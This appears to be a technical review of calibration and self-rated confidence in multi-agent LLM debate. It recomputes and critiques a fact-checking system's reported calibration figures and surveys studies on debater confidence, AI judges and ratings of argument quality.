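Chowdhury and colleagues use a table of what they call Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics to show that the system settles down as the debate proceeds. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it must lie between 0 and 1. The table's values start at about 1.14, and two of the later ones are negative, so they must be something else. They look most like average changes in the two debaters' combined self-ratings.

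That total jumps in the first round, as it did in the heart-damage debate, and it would jump again when the models swap sides and start over. The table's values rise again in the third and fourth rounds, when many of the swapped debates begin. Whatever these values represent, Chowdhury and colleagues don't report them separately for right and wrong verdicts.

### The calibration figure

The strongest-looking result is an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034, but it measures the system's final confidence, not the self-ratings. It was calculated from 118 verdicts, of which 113 (95.76%) were correct. These verdicts aren't from the system with the headline accuracy of 81.7%. Their accuracy is close to both the first run (95.0%) and the best-of-three ceiling (95.8%), and Chowdhury and colleagues don't say which verdicts they used. If they used the best of three, they needed the recorded answers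 to choose the verdicts.

They do publish the bins, and the numbers of wrong verdicts follow from the accuracies:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Wrong | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 75.00% | 0.6685 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 100.00% | 0.7365 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 95.00% | 0.8639 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 90 | 3 | 96.67% | 0.9768 |

The bins do give an ECE of 0.034. They also give the average confidence over all 118 verdicts:

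(4 × 0.6685 + 4 × 0.7365 + 20 × 0.8639 + 90 × 0.9768) / 118 = 0.939

If the system had reported the same confidences but been right 81.7% of the time, its average confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by 0.939 − 0.817 = 0.122. The ECE can't be smaller than this gap, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in the overall averages but add up in the ECE. It would therefore have been at least 0.12, more than three times the published figure. The confidences in the other two runs may have been lower, but Chowdhury and colleagues don't report them.

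The choice of weights has the same problem. Chowdhury and colleagues compared several weights for the share of judges in the majority and settled on 0.8, which cut the ECE from 0.180 at a weight of 0.6 to 0.034. They describe this as reducing overconfidence, but only five of the 118 verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can add at most 5/118, or 0.042, to the ECE. Most of the 0.180 must therefore have come from underconfidence, and the heavier weight helped by raising confidence towards an accuracy of nearly 96%. The weight of 0.6 might well have been the better choice for a system that is right 81.7% of the time, since the same arithmetic puts average confidence at that weight between 0.78 and 0.86.

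The improvement also came from changing how much the judges' agreement counts, so it can't be credited to the self-ratings. Chowdhury and colleagues don't give an ECE without the self-reflection adjustment. The adjustment seems to have raised many confidence scores. In the first run and in the best of three, the judges were unanimous on no more than 45% of claims, or about 54, yet 90 verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.9, so about 36 of those must have come from split panels. Without the self-reflection adjustment, a 2–1 verdict with the full role-switching bonus reaches 0.9 only if the judges' scores average about 8.9 out of 10. In the heart-damage debate, the published scores averaged about 7.2. Unless the judges were usually far more generous, or the system counts inconclusive votes as support before working out the majority, winners' self-ratings must have raised many split verdicts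 to at least 0.9. Raising confidence improves calibration when nearly every verdict is right, but would probably worsen it at 81.7% accuracy.

A low ECE doesn't show that errors can be identified from the confidence, either. Three of the five wrong verdicts were in the top bin, where the average confidence was 0.977. If verdicts in the same bin count as ties, the AUROC is about 0.60. Depending on the order within the bins, it could be from 0.35, which is worse than guessing, to 0.85, which would be very useful.

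### What 120 claims could have shown

Suppose that Chowdhury and colleagues had computed an AUROC for the winner's self-rating, using the 98 right and 22 wrong verdicts of the majority vote. A modest but real signal might have an AUROC of 0.60. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of such a figure. They devised it for radiologists' ratings of medical images, but it applies to any score that is meant to separate two groups:

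SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n_r − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_w − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_r · n_w) }

Here A is the AUROC, and n_r and n_w are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts. Q₁ is the chance that two random right verdicts both score above a random wrong one, and Q₂ is the chance that a random right verdict scores above two random wrong ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A/(2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A²/(1 + A).

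With A = 0.60, Q₁ is 0.429, Q₂ is 0.450 and the standard error is 0.064. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.47 to 0.73, which includes 0.5, the value for guessing. For a formal test against chance, the statistical software company GraphPad calculates the standard error as if the true AUROC were 0.5, which gives 0.068. An observed 0.60 is then 1.46 standard errors above chance, and luck alone would produce a result at least that far from 0.5 about 14% of the time.

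The observed AUROC would have to be at least 0.634 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true AUROC were 0.60, a study of this size would get a significant result only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 420 claims with the same error rate. The main limit is the number of errors, since the study has only 22 wrong verdicts. Running the same claims again would add some information, but much less than new claims would.

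These figures may be too optimistic. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard large-sample methods usually produce error bars that are too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. Hanley and McNeil's interval also relies on a large-sample approximation.

In PROClaim, the verdict also determines which model wins. If one model rates itself more generously and one kind of verdict is wrong more often, the self-rating could appear to predict errors when it only reflects which model won. Analysing the two kinds of verdict separately would remove this problem but leave even fewer errors in each group.

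Comparing the two debaters' self-ratings on each claim makes better use of the data, because it gives 120 comparisons instead of relying on only 22 errors. If the self-ratings were unrelated to correctness, the debater on the correct side would have the higher total about 60 times. A count of 72, or a win rate of 0.60, would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

PROClaim already runs every debate a second time with the sides swapped, so any tendency of one model to rate itself higher would cancel out across the two debates. Testing whether the self-ratings track correctness requires only the ratings, the sides and the recorded answers. Chowdhury and colleagues have publicly released code and data, and they already used their execution logs to count how often debaters conceded a point. If the logs keep the ratings from both debates, the team could run this test without any new debates.

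## Are debating models more confident when they are right?

None of the studies below asked debaters to rate the logic, novelty or rebuttal of their own arguments. The closest evidence comes from stated confidence, which researchers have studied much more. Debating models tend to report slightly higher confidence when they are right, but some give nearly every answer the maximum score. Confidence tracks correctness noticeably better when reasoning models answer short questions alone.

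### Models answering alone

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that models can report fairly well-calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside help. The two findings are compatible, since a model can give a doubtful answer a low probability and still be unable to find the mistake. Both predate today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

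More recent work suggests that reconsidering an answer unaided can help a little. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions, then asked them to reconsider the questions on which they disagreed, without giving them new information. The share of right answers on those questions rose from 36.9% to 42.2%. The copies corrected 727 wrong answers but also abandoned 452 right ones.

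The most favourable evidence that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones comes from reasoning models. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three mid-sized open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1) on 17 question sets. The models gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 100. The average AUROC was 0.713 in mathematics, 0.738 in science and other technical subjects, and 0.685 in the humanities. It was 0.792 in both engineering and business, but only 0.574 in law. Each AUROC compares answers across different questions, so part of the separation may come from lower confidence on hard questions.

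Results for longer answers are less encouraging. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a test of scientific question answering, found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in ordinary instruction-tuned models. Reasoning models did slightly better, mainly the gpt-oss family on two difficult question sets. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that asking reasoning models directly for their confidence worked poorly on long-form reasoning. Del and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice questions, whereas a debater's argument is closer to long-form reasoning.

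Some commercial models do well on short questions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 of them 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

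Brier = (1/N) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the answer is right and 0.81 if wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser.

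The Brier score depends on both accuracy and the quality of the confidence. Comparing it with the score for constant confidence helps to separate the two. A model that is right with probability a and always reports a has an expected score of a(1 − a). Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so always reporting 0.827 would have given it a score of 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was 28% lower, which is possible only if its average confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

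The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time. Stating 70.5% confidence in every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.208, and the volunteer scored about half that. The volunteer's confidence was therefore more informative than Gemini's, even though their Brier scores were almost equal. The mixture of questions also made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones than it would be in a debate, since the colour of a kiosk is obviously harder to know than the answer to a sum.

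Discrimination becomes harder to measure as models improve, because they make too few mistakes. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) examined the probability attached to each model's chosen answer and found GPT-6 Luna slightly underconfident on specialist exam questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049 in one language and 0.062 in the other. A rule that sent every answer with a probability below 0.90 for review would have flagged 37 answers in Spanish, only three of them wrong, and 45 in English, only four of them wrong. The study gives no AUROC for this model on the exam because there were so few errors. On another set of questions, Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331, so its confidence separated right from wrong answers well but was far too high overall.

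### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates on six policy motions, using ten models. After each of its three speeches, a debater bet privately on winning. They also ran debates between copies of the same model and told each copy that its opponent was equally capable. In one version they added that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they let both debaters see the bets.

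| Opponent | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, with bets visible | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| A copy, with the chance given as 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Calibrated bets would average 50%, so the closing average of 83.3% was 33 points too high. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both debaters finished above 75%. This can happen in a single debate even if both are well calibrated, because neither had seen the other's latest speech, so Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling it mathematically impossible. Across many debates, though, calibrated bets would still average 50%, so the averages are better evidence of overconfidence.

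A difference in strength can't explain the models' confidence when they debate copies of themselves. Even when the models knew that their chance of winning was 50%, their average bet rose to 57.1%. The average should not have risen, because an argument that improves one copy's chances must reduce the other's by the same amount.

Reasoning models were no better in this setting. The three highest levels of average opening confidence, from 77.5% to 79.1%, came from o3-mini, QwQ-32B and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. However, Prasad and Nguyen found no overall relationship between model type and overconfidence. These models are older than those in the 2026 tests, so the result may not hold for current ones.

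The experiment shows that the bets were too high, but it can't show whether higher bets went with more wins. A debater that bet 90 might well have won more often than one that bet 75, but policy motions have no recorded answer to check against, and the AI judges disagreed with one another and gave different verdicts on identical debates.

### Debates with a recorded answer

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B) on difficult arithmetic problems and exam questions, all with known answers. Each copy gave an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100, then revised its answer twice after reading the other copies' answers, reasons and confidence. Before any exchange, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.024 for Llama, 0.083 for Qwen and 0.166 for Ministral, on a scale where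 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The scores could hardly have been informative, because between 78.5% and 95.6% of them, depending on the model, were exactly 100. Ministral, which gave 100 most often, answered 24.7% of the arithmetic problems and 53.7% of the exam questions correctly in a single attempt. At either accuracy, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.55, even if every score below 100 had belonged to a wrong answer, because nearly all comparisons between a right and a wrong answer would have been ties.

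Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with two other ways of revising answers. In one, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In the other, it also saw other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems. The table below gives average confidence in right answers minus average confidence in wrong ones after the final round, in points out of 100.

| Model and test | Revising alone | Debate | Unrelated reasoning |
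|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Ministral, arithmetic | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen, exams | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Ministral, exams | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama, exams | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate than after solo revision in all six cases, averaging 2.5 points instead of 4.7. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity, which they think raises confidence whether or not an answer is right. That explanation is doubtful because the average difference also fell to about 2.5 points in their control, where the prompt contained other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems. Adding other copies' text to the prompt may have reduced the difference regardless of what the text was about.

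Of these studies, *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) has the task most similar to PROClaim's. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decided whether a body of evidence supported a claim. One acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as a domain expert, but each could reach its own verdict. They first judged the claim independently, then read one another's arguments and could revise their verdicts. Ji used 1,950 examples from six test sets, including one of scientific claims.

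The copies' confidence in the second round correlated much more strongly with their confidence in the first round (0.69) than with correctness (0.10). The AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.606, which is still weak. Higher confidence didn't always mean higher accuracy. The copies were right in 62.9% of cases with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with about 58% of those at 0.9 or above.

These figures appear to combine test sets of very different difficulty. The panel was correct about 85% of the time on one set and about 50% on another, where it rejected nearly every claim. High confidence on the second set could explain much of the poor result in the top band, even if confidence tracked correct answers better within the other sets.

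In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) covered the widest range of tasks, from medical exams and financial questions to programming. They ran 7,300 tasks with open models of between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, usually in groups of three, five or seven. In most of the non-programming tasks, the agents answered independently, then saw one another's answers, explanations and confidence for up to four more rounds. Average confidence rose between the first and last rounds by 10.49 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.54 points in those that ended with a right one.

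Final confidence was nevertheless higher in the debates that ended correctly, at 93.10 against 89.34. If the averages cover the same debates, subtracting the gains gives the starting levels:

right: 93.10 − 5.54 = 87.56

wrong: 89.34 − 10.49 = 78.85

The difference therefore shrank by more than half, from 8.7 points in the first round to 3.8 by the end. Low confidence was a fairly useful warning of a wrong answer in the first round, but it had become less useful by the end.

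Confidence may have risen more in wrong debates mostly because it started lower and had more room to rise. Wrong debates gained 10.49 of the 21.15 points available below 100, or about 50%, while right debates gained 5.54 of 12.44, or about 45%. When agents changed their answers, the rise in confidence was a more useful sign of correctness, at 10.56 points in debates that ended correctly and 7.42 in those that didn't.

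How quickly the agents agreed was a stronger signal of correctness than their confidence. Pitre and colleagues found that 82.1% of debates that ended after one round were correct, compared with 46.4% of longer ones. Easy questions probably account for much of this gap, but its size suggests that the 3.8-point difference in final confidence adds little.

The studies disagree on whether an exchange makes confidence more or less informative. Ji found a higher AUROC afterwards. Pitre and colleagues found that the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found a smaller difference after an exchange than after solo revision. *Not One Belief*, which studied a user trying to persuade a model, also found a higher AUROC for stated confidence afterwards. Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. If scores of 90 and 80 become 99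 and 98, the difference falls from 10 points to 1, but the AUROC doesn't change because the order is the same. Pitre and colleagues' averages therefore show that the numerical value of final confidence is less informative, but they can't establish that discrimination got worse.

### A side, an opponent and a majority

The studies with recorded answers let agents choose their verdicts, whereas PROClaim assigns its debaters a side to defend. A model that chooses its own answer can pick the one it finds more probable, and its confidence can reflect the same information. When the side is assigned, the answer no longer depends on what the model finds probable, so the confidence of a debater on the wrong side would be informative only if the debater could report low confidence in the answer it was defending.

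Of the four debate studies, only Prasad and Nguyen assigned sides throughout, and their topics had no recorded correct answers. The most relevant experiment would therefore apply their design to factual claims. It would also need to test current reasoning models, because none of the four studies reports a separate AUROC for a strong reasoning model.

The debaters' bets went up, although an opponent ought to make a debater less confident, at least when it raises a good objection. Prasad and Nguyen did not test a model writing three speeches without an opponent, so the rise might come from building a longer case for one side, with the opponent making little difference. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, the small models' final confidence averaged 94.0 after debate and 93.6 after solo revision. This is consistent with that explanation, although scores so close to the maximum leave little room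 for any effect to show.

Pressure to agree mainly affects systems in which agents can change their answers. Hao and colleagues separated it from ordinary instability by asking each copy of GPT-4o to reconsider both with and without seeing the others' answers. On the disputed questions, 37.0% of answers changed even without that information. Among the answers that had stayed the same, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer once the model could see it. These switches corrected 349 answers and spoiled 295, while another 316 went from one wrong answer to another. (The study also measured first-round confidence, from word probabilities instead of a stated number, and found only modest differences between right and wrong answers.)

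In Wu, Li and Li's (2025) *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, teams of agents solved logic puzzles by working out which characters were lying. An agent that faced a wrong majority reached the right answer in only 3.6% to 34.4% of cases, depending on the model. Showing the agents one another's confidence had no significant effect on accuracy. Debate still helped overall. With three agents, it raised the share of puzzles that the team solved completely from 17.3% to 69.3% for the smallest puzzles and from 3.3% to 36.0% for the largest listed in this comparison. Debate can therefore be useful even when agents' confidence is unreliable, because they can still learn from the content of an argument.

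PROClaim's debaters can't simply join the majority, since each has a side to defend. That should keep their self-ratings from rising because they adopted someone else's answer. But the ratings may be more distorted by the tendency to become surer of a case while arguing for it. The role switch doesn't remove that tendency, because each model still has to defend a side in the second debate.

### From an answer to an argument

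The problem of identical scores may be the least likely to carry over to self-reflection scores. Self-ratings in PROClaim's sample debate range from 0.30 to 0.85, so its debaters used much of the scale. Asking for three separate ratings may encourage more variation than asking for one probability, though a single debate is weak evidence for that.

Rising scores would be a more serious problem, because the winner's ratings affect PROClaim's confidence in the verdict. Suppose a winner's self-reflection score drifted upwards by 0.103 during a debate, as much as the bets did between different models. If no limit in the formula applied, it would add 0.6 × 0.103, or about 0.06, to the confidence in the verdict, even if the case had not improved. It is unknown whether self-ratings drift this way. In the sample debate, one debater's total rose by 0.097 between rounds and the other's stayed the same.

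The weak discrimination of stated confidence doesn't carry over directly to logic ratings, because the two scores measure different things. Stated confidence should be higher when the answer is right, so a low AUROC is a failure at the task. A logic rating should rise with the coherence of the argument, whichever side it supports. Better self-knowledge would therefore improve stated confidence without necessarily making logic ratings a better guide to the truth. The ratings can help identify the right answer only if the correct side tends to produce better arguments and the debaters' scores reflect that difference.

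Ji gives some evidence on the first condition, using automatic measures of 3,000 debate arguments instead of self-ratings. Coherence correlated with correctness at 0.19, somewhat higher than stated confidence at 0.10. Informativeness, which is closer to novelty, correlated at −0.21, so arguments with more new material came more often from agents that were wrong. If self-ratings behaved the same way, the logic and novelty ratings in PROClaim's weighted total would partly cancel each other out.

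## Do ratings of logic go with correct answers?

An accurate rating of logic can still favour the wrong side, because good reasoning from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion. How often this happens has to be measured, and the experiments below use other models' ratings of arguments, or the probabilities of the arguments' words, rather than debaters' ratings of their own logic. Models have become good at picking the correct one of two answers, but there is little evidence that they do it by rating the logic.

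### Valid arguments for false conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument "all antibiotics kill viruses, penicillin is an antibiotic, so penicillin kills viruses" is valid but unsound, because its first premise is false. Its conclusion is also false. The argument "penicillin comes from a mould, so it kills many bacteria" has a true premise and a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. A careful rater would give the first argument a high mark for logic and the second a low one, and so would favour the false claim.

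A sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so in a strictly deductive debate, the debater defending a false claim has to use a false premise or a faulty inference. A logic rating can detect only the faulty inference. It should therefore separate the two sides best when both start from true premises, and it fails when the wrong side reasons well from a false premise.

In real debates, evidence such as medical abstracts makes a conclusion more or less likely without proving it. Careful reasoning from true premises can therefore still lead to a false conclusion, for instance when the first few trials of a drug look good by chance.

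PROClaim gives its debaters published abstracts, which should keep out some false premises. The abstracts don't rule out faulty inferences, and the logic rating may miss those too. For example, the debater defending the false claim about heart damage rated its own logic highly although its argument missed the point.

### When the best-rated argument wins

In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) used ratings of arguments to help choose an answer. Three, five or seven agents each proposed an answer and gave their reasoning in up to five sentences. If they all agreed after the first round, the debate ended. Otherwise GPT-5-mini, as the judge, rated each agent from 0 to 5 on eight criteria: factual grounding, logical structure, evidence quality, clarity, relevance of premises, sufficiency of premises, handling of counterarguments, and specificity.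 The answer whose supporters had the highest average total led the round. If the same answer led again after a second round, it won; otherwise, a majority vote decided.

The table shows the percentage accuracy with three agents, followed in brackets by the difference from a plain majority vote in percentage points. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, with up to ten options per question. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and CUAD has yes-or-no questions about contracts. Each figure is an average of five runs on 100 questions.

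| Agents | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 67.2 (+6.8) | 39.2 (+2.8) | 68.2 (+0.6) | 64.8 (+0.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 (+0.4) | 46.0 (+1.0) | 67.6 (+0.6) | 69.8 (+2.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6 (+0.4) | 54.6 (+0.8) | 68.6 (−0.2) | 70.8 (−0.2) |
| One of each | 73.0 (0.0) | 49.8 (−0.4) | 69.4 (−0.8) | 70.6 (+0.8) |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.2 (0.0) | 83.2 (+0.6) | 76.8 (−0.2) | 80.2 (−0.4) |

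Of the 20 differences, only Phi-4-mini's on MMLU is large. The average difference is 0.8 points, or 0.5 without that result. Bilgin and colleagues found the result statistically significant, but they compared it with a single Phi-4-mini agent, which scored 55.0%, rather than with the majority vote. The gain still looks real, since it grew to 8.4 points with five agents and 9.0 with seven.

The link between high ratings and correct answers may have little to do with argument quality. GPT-5-mini answers 90.8% of these MMLU questions correctly by itself, so it could have given high ratings to arguments for answers it already knew to be right. The rubric makes this more likely, because full marks for factual grounding require facts that are "all verifiable and accurate". Logical structure accounts for only 5 of the 40 points, and Bilgin and colleagues don't report how well any single criterion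 identified the right answer.

The pattern of gains partly fits this explanation. The judge helped most when weak agents answered general-knowledge questions, and on average it didn't help when the agents were copies of itself. But Llama scores only 69.4% alone on MMLU, so it should have gained there too, and it gained only 0.4 points. If the Llama agents usually agreed in the first round, the judge had few chances to change the result.

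The contract questions come closer to a test of argument quality. The judge's prompt contains the agents' arguments but not the contract, so its ratings are very unlikely to reflect prior knowledge of the answer. On these questions, the differences ranged from −0.4 to +2.6 points and averaged 0.6, which isn't clearly different from zero given how much the runs varied.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested more directly whether judges rely on what they know. Eleven models answered questions and also judged whether other, mostly weaker models had answered the same questions correctly. The researchers scored these judgments using F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the judge accepted. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 90.8 on questions it had answered correctly and 35.3 on those it had got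 wrong. The other ten models also scored higher on questions they had answered correctly.

This gap exaggerates the importance of knowledge. Other models also tend to get the questions wrong that the judge gets wrong, and F1 falls when few of the answers are right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its F1 is 93 if nine in ten answers are right but 51 if only two in ten are, even though it judges equally well in both cases. Once Lin and colleagues accounted for whether the judged answer was right, they found only a weak link between solving a question and judging it.

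The judges were also too lenient. Averaged over all the tasks, each accepted between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than were correct. When the judges used their own answers as a reference, the correlation between solving and judging rose by 0.35 on average, which suggests that they otherwise made limited use of what they knew.

### Choosing the correct one of two answers

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges can tell a right answer from a wrong one written in the same style. They built 350 pairs of answers from hard questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory choices counted as wrong.

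GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a basic prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that had it write its own answer first. A judge that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, because it would have to be right in both orders, although Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing. A score near 50% is what one would expect from a judge whose preferences are consistent but unrelated to correctness.

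Reasoning models did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning effort and 80.9% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1, which PROClaim uses as its Critic, scored 73.1% overall but only 59.1% on the knowledge questions, which are probably the closest to medical claims.

Scores have risen further since. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3 chose the right answer in 93.5% of JudgeBench pairs, Qwen3.6-27B in 90.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 71.4%. These percentages match 72, 70 and 55 pairs out of 77, so small differences between models mean little, and the scoring rule may differ from the original one. Even so, the best current judges can clearly pick most of the right answers.

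That ability needn't come from reading the arguments. Tan and colleagues also had the models solve the problems, and GPT-4o's overall score was 54.6%, close to its 56.6% as a judge. Judging ought to be easier, since a judge can guess between two options. If GPT-4o had picked the right answer whenever it could solve the problem, and otherwise tossed a coin for each order, its expected score would have been

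54.6 + 0.25 × (100 − 54.6) = 65.9%

The same calculation for each subject gives the middle column below.

| Subject | Solved alone | Expected as judge | Actual as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 48.7% | 61.5% | 50.7% |
| Reasoning | 53.1% | 64.8% | 54.1% |
| Mathematics | 58.9% | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| Coding | 73.8% | 80.4% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o did better than expected only in mathematics, perhaps because the written steps made errors easier to spot. In coding, it did worse when shown a correct program than when it wrote its own. The expected scores are somewhat too high because GPT-4o's success on these questions varied between attempts, but this probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall in coding. The samples are small, with 56 pairs in mathematics and 42 in coding.

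JudgeBench also hints at how well models rate their own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o but only 44.8% on a second set made from its own right and wrong answers. The second set was harder in general, but GPT-4o's score fell much less, from 56.6% to 53.9%. Tan and colleagues had selected questions that Claude answered inconsistently, which partly explains its low score, but a reliable self-rating would be most useful on those questions.

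All of these judges gave an overall choice, whereas PROClaim adds up separate ratings. Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches. They had each judge compare answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail, and then fitted weights so that the weighted sum matched the reference labels. Across 17 datasets, most of them records of which answer people or models preferred, this raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. On JudgeBench, where the labels record correct answers, it seems to have lowered Kimi-K3's accuracy from 93.5% to 80.5%. A few hundred pairs may be too few to fit 87 weights. PROClaim's formula has only three weights, but there is no sign that anyone fitted them to correct answers.

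The qualities that matter most for correctness were also among those on which judges agreed least. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9% of the separate comparisons on average. For the correctness of the final answer, the figure was 66.0%, and for factual accuracy it was 64.2%. (Some of this is to be expected, since judges who disagree about which answer is correct will often prefer different ones.)

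Models can rate logic quite accurately if the task is narrow enough. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single general judge agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. Five specialised judges, one checking the final answer and four looking for particular kinds of faulty step, reached an F1 of 0.93. PROClaim's debaters give one number for the flow and structure of a whole argument, which is closer to the general judge's task.

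### Word probabilities and judged reasoning

The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words could indicate good reasoning without running a second model. Keramati and colleagues tested this in *The Confident Liar*, where GPT-4o-mini debated the quality of school essays. One agent argued for an essay's strengths, the other criticised it, and a third model set the score. GPT-5-mini rated the two agents' reasoning.

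Word probabilities were more informative about the supportive agent than the critical one. Their correlation with the reasoning ratings averaged 0.335 for the supportive agent and 0.177 for the critical agent. The AUROC for detecting critically flawed reasoning was also higher for the supportive agent, at 0.804 against 0.634.

A companion paper, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), gives a plausible reason for the difference. The supportive agent's serious failures often involved invented evidence, which may show up as improbable words. The critical agent's failures were mostly procedural, and a model can break a procedural rule in predictable words. For example, the agent commented on placeholders such as "@CAPS1", which stand for names removed from the essays, although its instructions told it to ignore them.

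These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers computed many statistics from the word probabilities, including averages, ranges and slopes over different parts of the text, and reported the best one for each comparison. They didn't test those choices on a fresh set of essays, so some of the apparent success may be luck. The best statistic also differed between the two essay sets. For the supportive agent's overall rating, it was the median over the whole response in one set and the range over the first three tokens in the other.

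The first three tokens come before any reasoning, so their probabilities can't measure the quality of a completed inference. They might instead reflect how the model began its response or how unusual the essay was.

There was also little variation in the ratings to predict. GPT-5-mini gave the top mark for following instructions in 76.5% of cases, for justification in 79.3% and for use of evidence in 93.1%.

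Neither paper measured whether better-rated reasoning led to more accurate essay scores. *The Confident Liar* lists this among its research questions but gives no result, and the companion paper leaves the accuracy of the final score outside its scope. The test would be possible because trained human raters had already scored the essays. Ji came closer to an answer, finding a weak link between automatically measured coherence and correct verdicts.

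### Better-rated reasoning and portfolio returns

*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of reasoning with an outcome, the performance of a stock portfolio. Agents running on GPT-5-mini used information from the previous quarter to debate how to divide money among up to 35 stocks. A simulation then held the portfolio for the next quarter at historical prices. GPT-5 rated the agents' reasoning from 0 to 1 on logical validity, support from evidence, consideration of alternatives and causal reasoning. It was told not to judge whether the predictions were accurate, so these ratings are more like PROClaim's logic rating than like the ratings of Bilgin and colleagues.

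Over 210 runs, the average of the four ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) and 0.03 with total return. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

Returns are a weak stand-in for correctness, however. A well-reasoned portfolio can lose money because of a war or an unexpected change in interest rates, and a badly reasoned one can profit from the same event. If a rating is related to returns only through the soundness of the decision, then

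correlation(rating, return) = correlation(rating, soundness) × correlation(soundness, return)

Suppose, for illustration, that soundness has a correlation of 0.2 with a quarter's return. A rating that tracked soundness fairly well, with a correlation of 0.5, would then have a correlation of only 0.10 with returns. The observed correlation is 0.07, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.21, so the ratings could track soundness that well.

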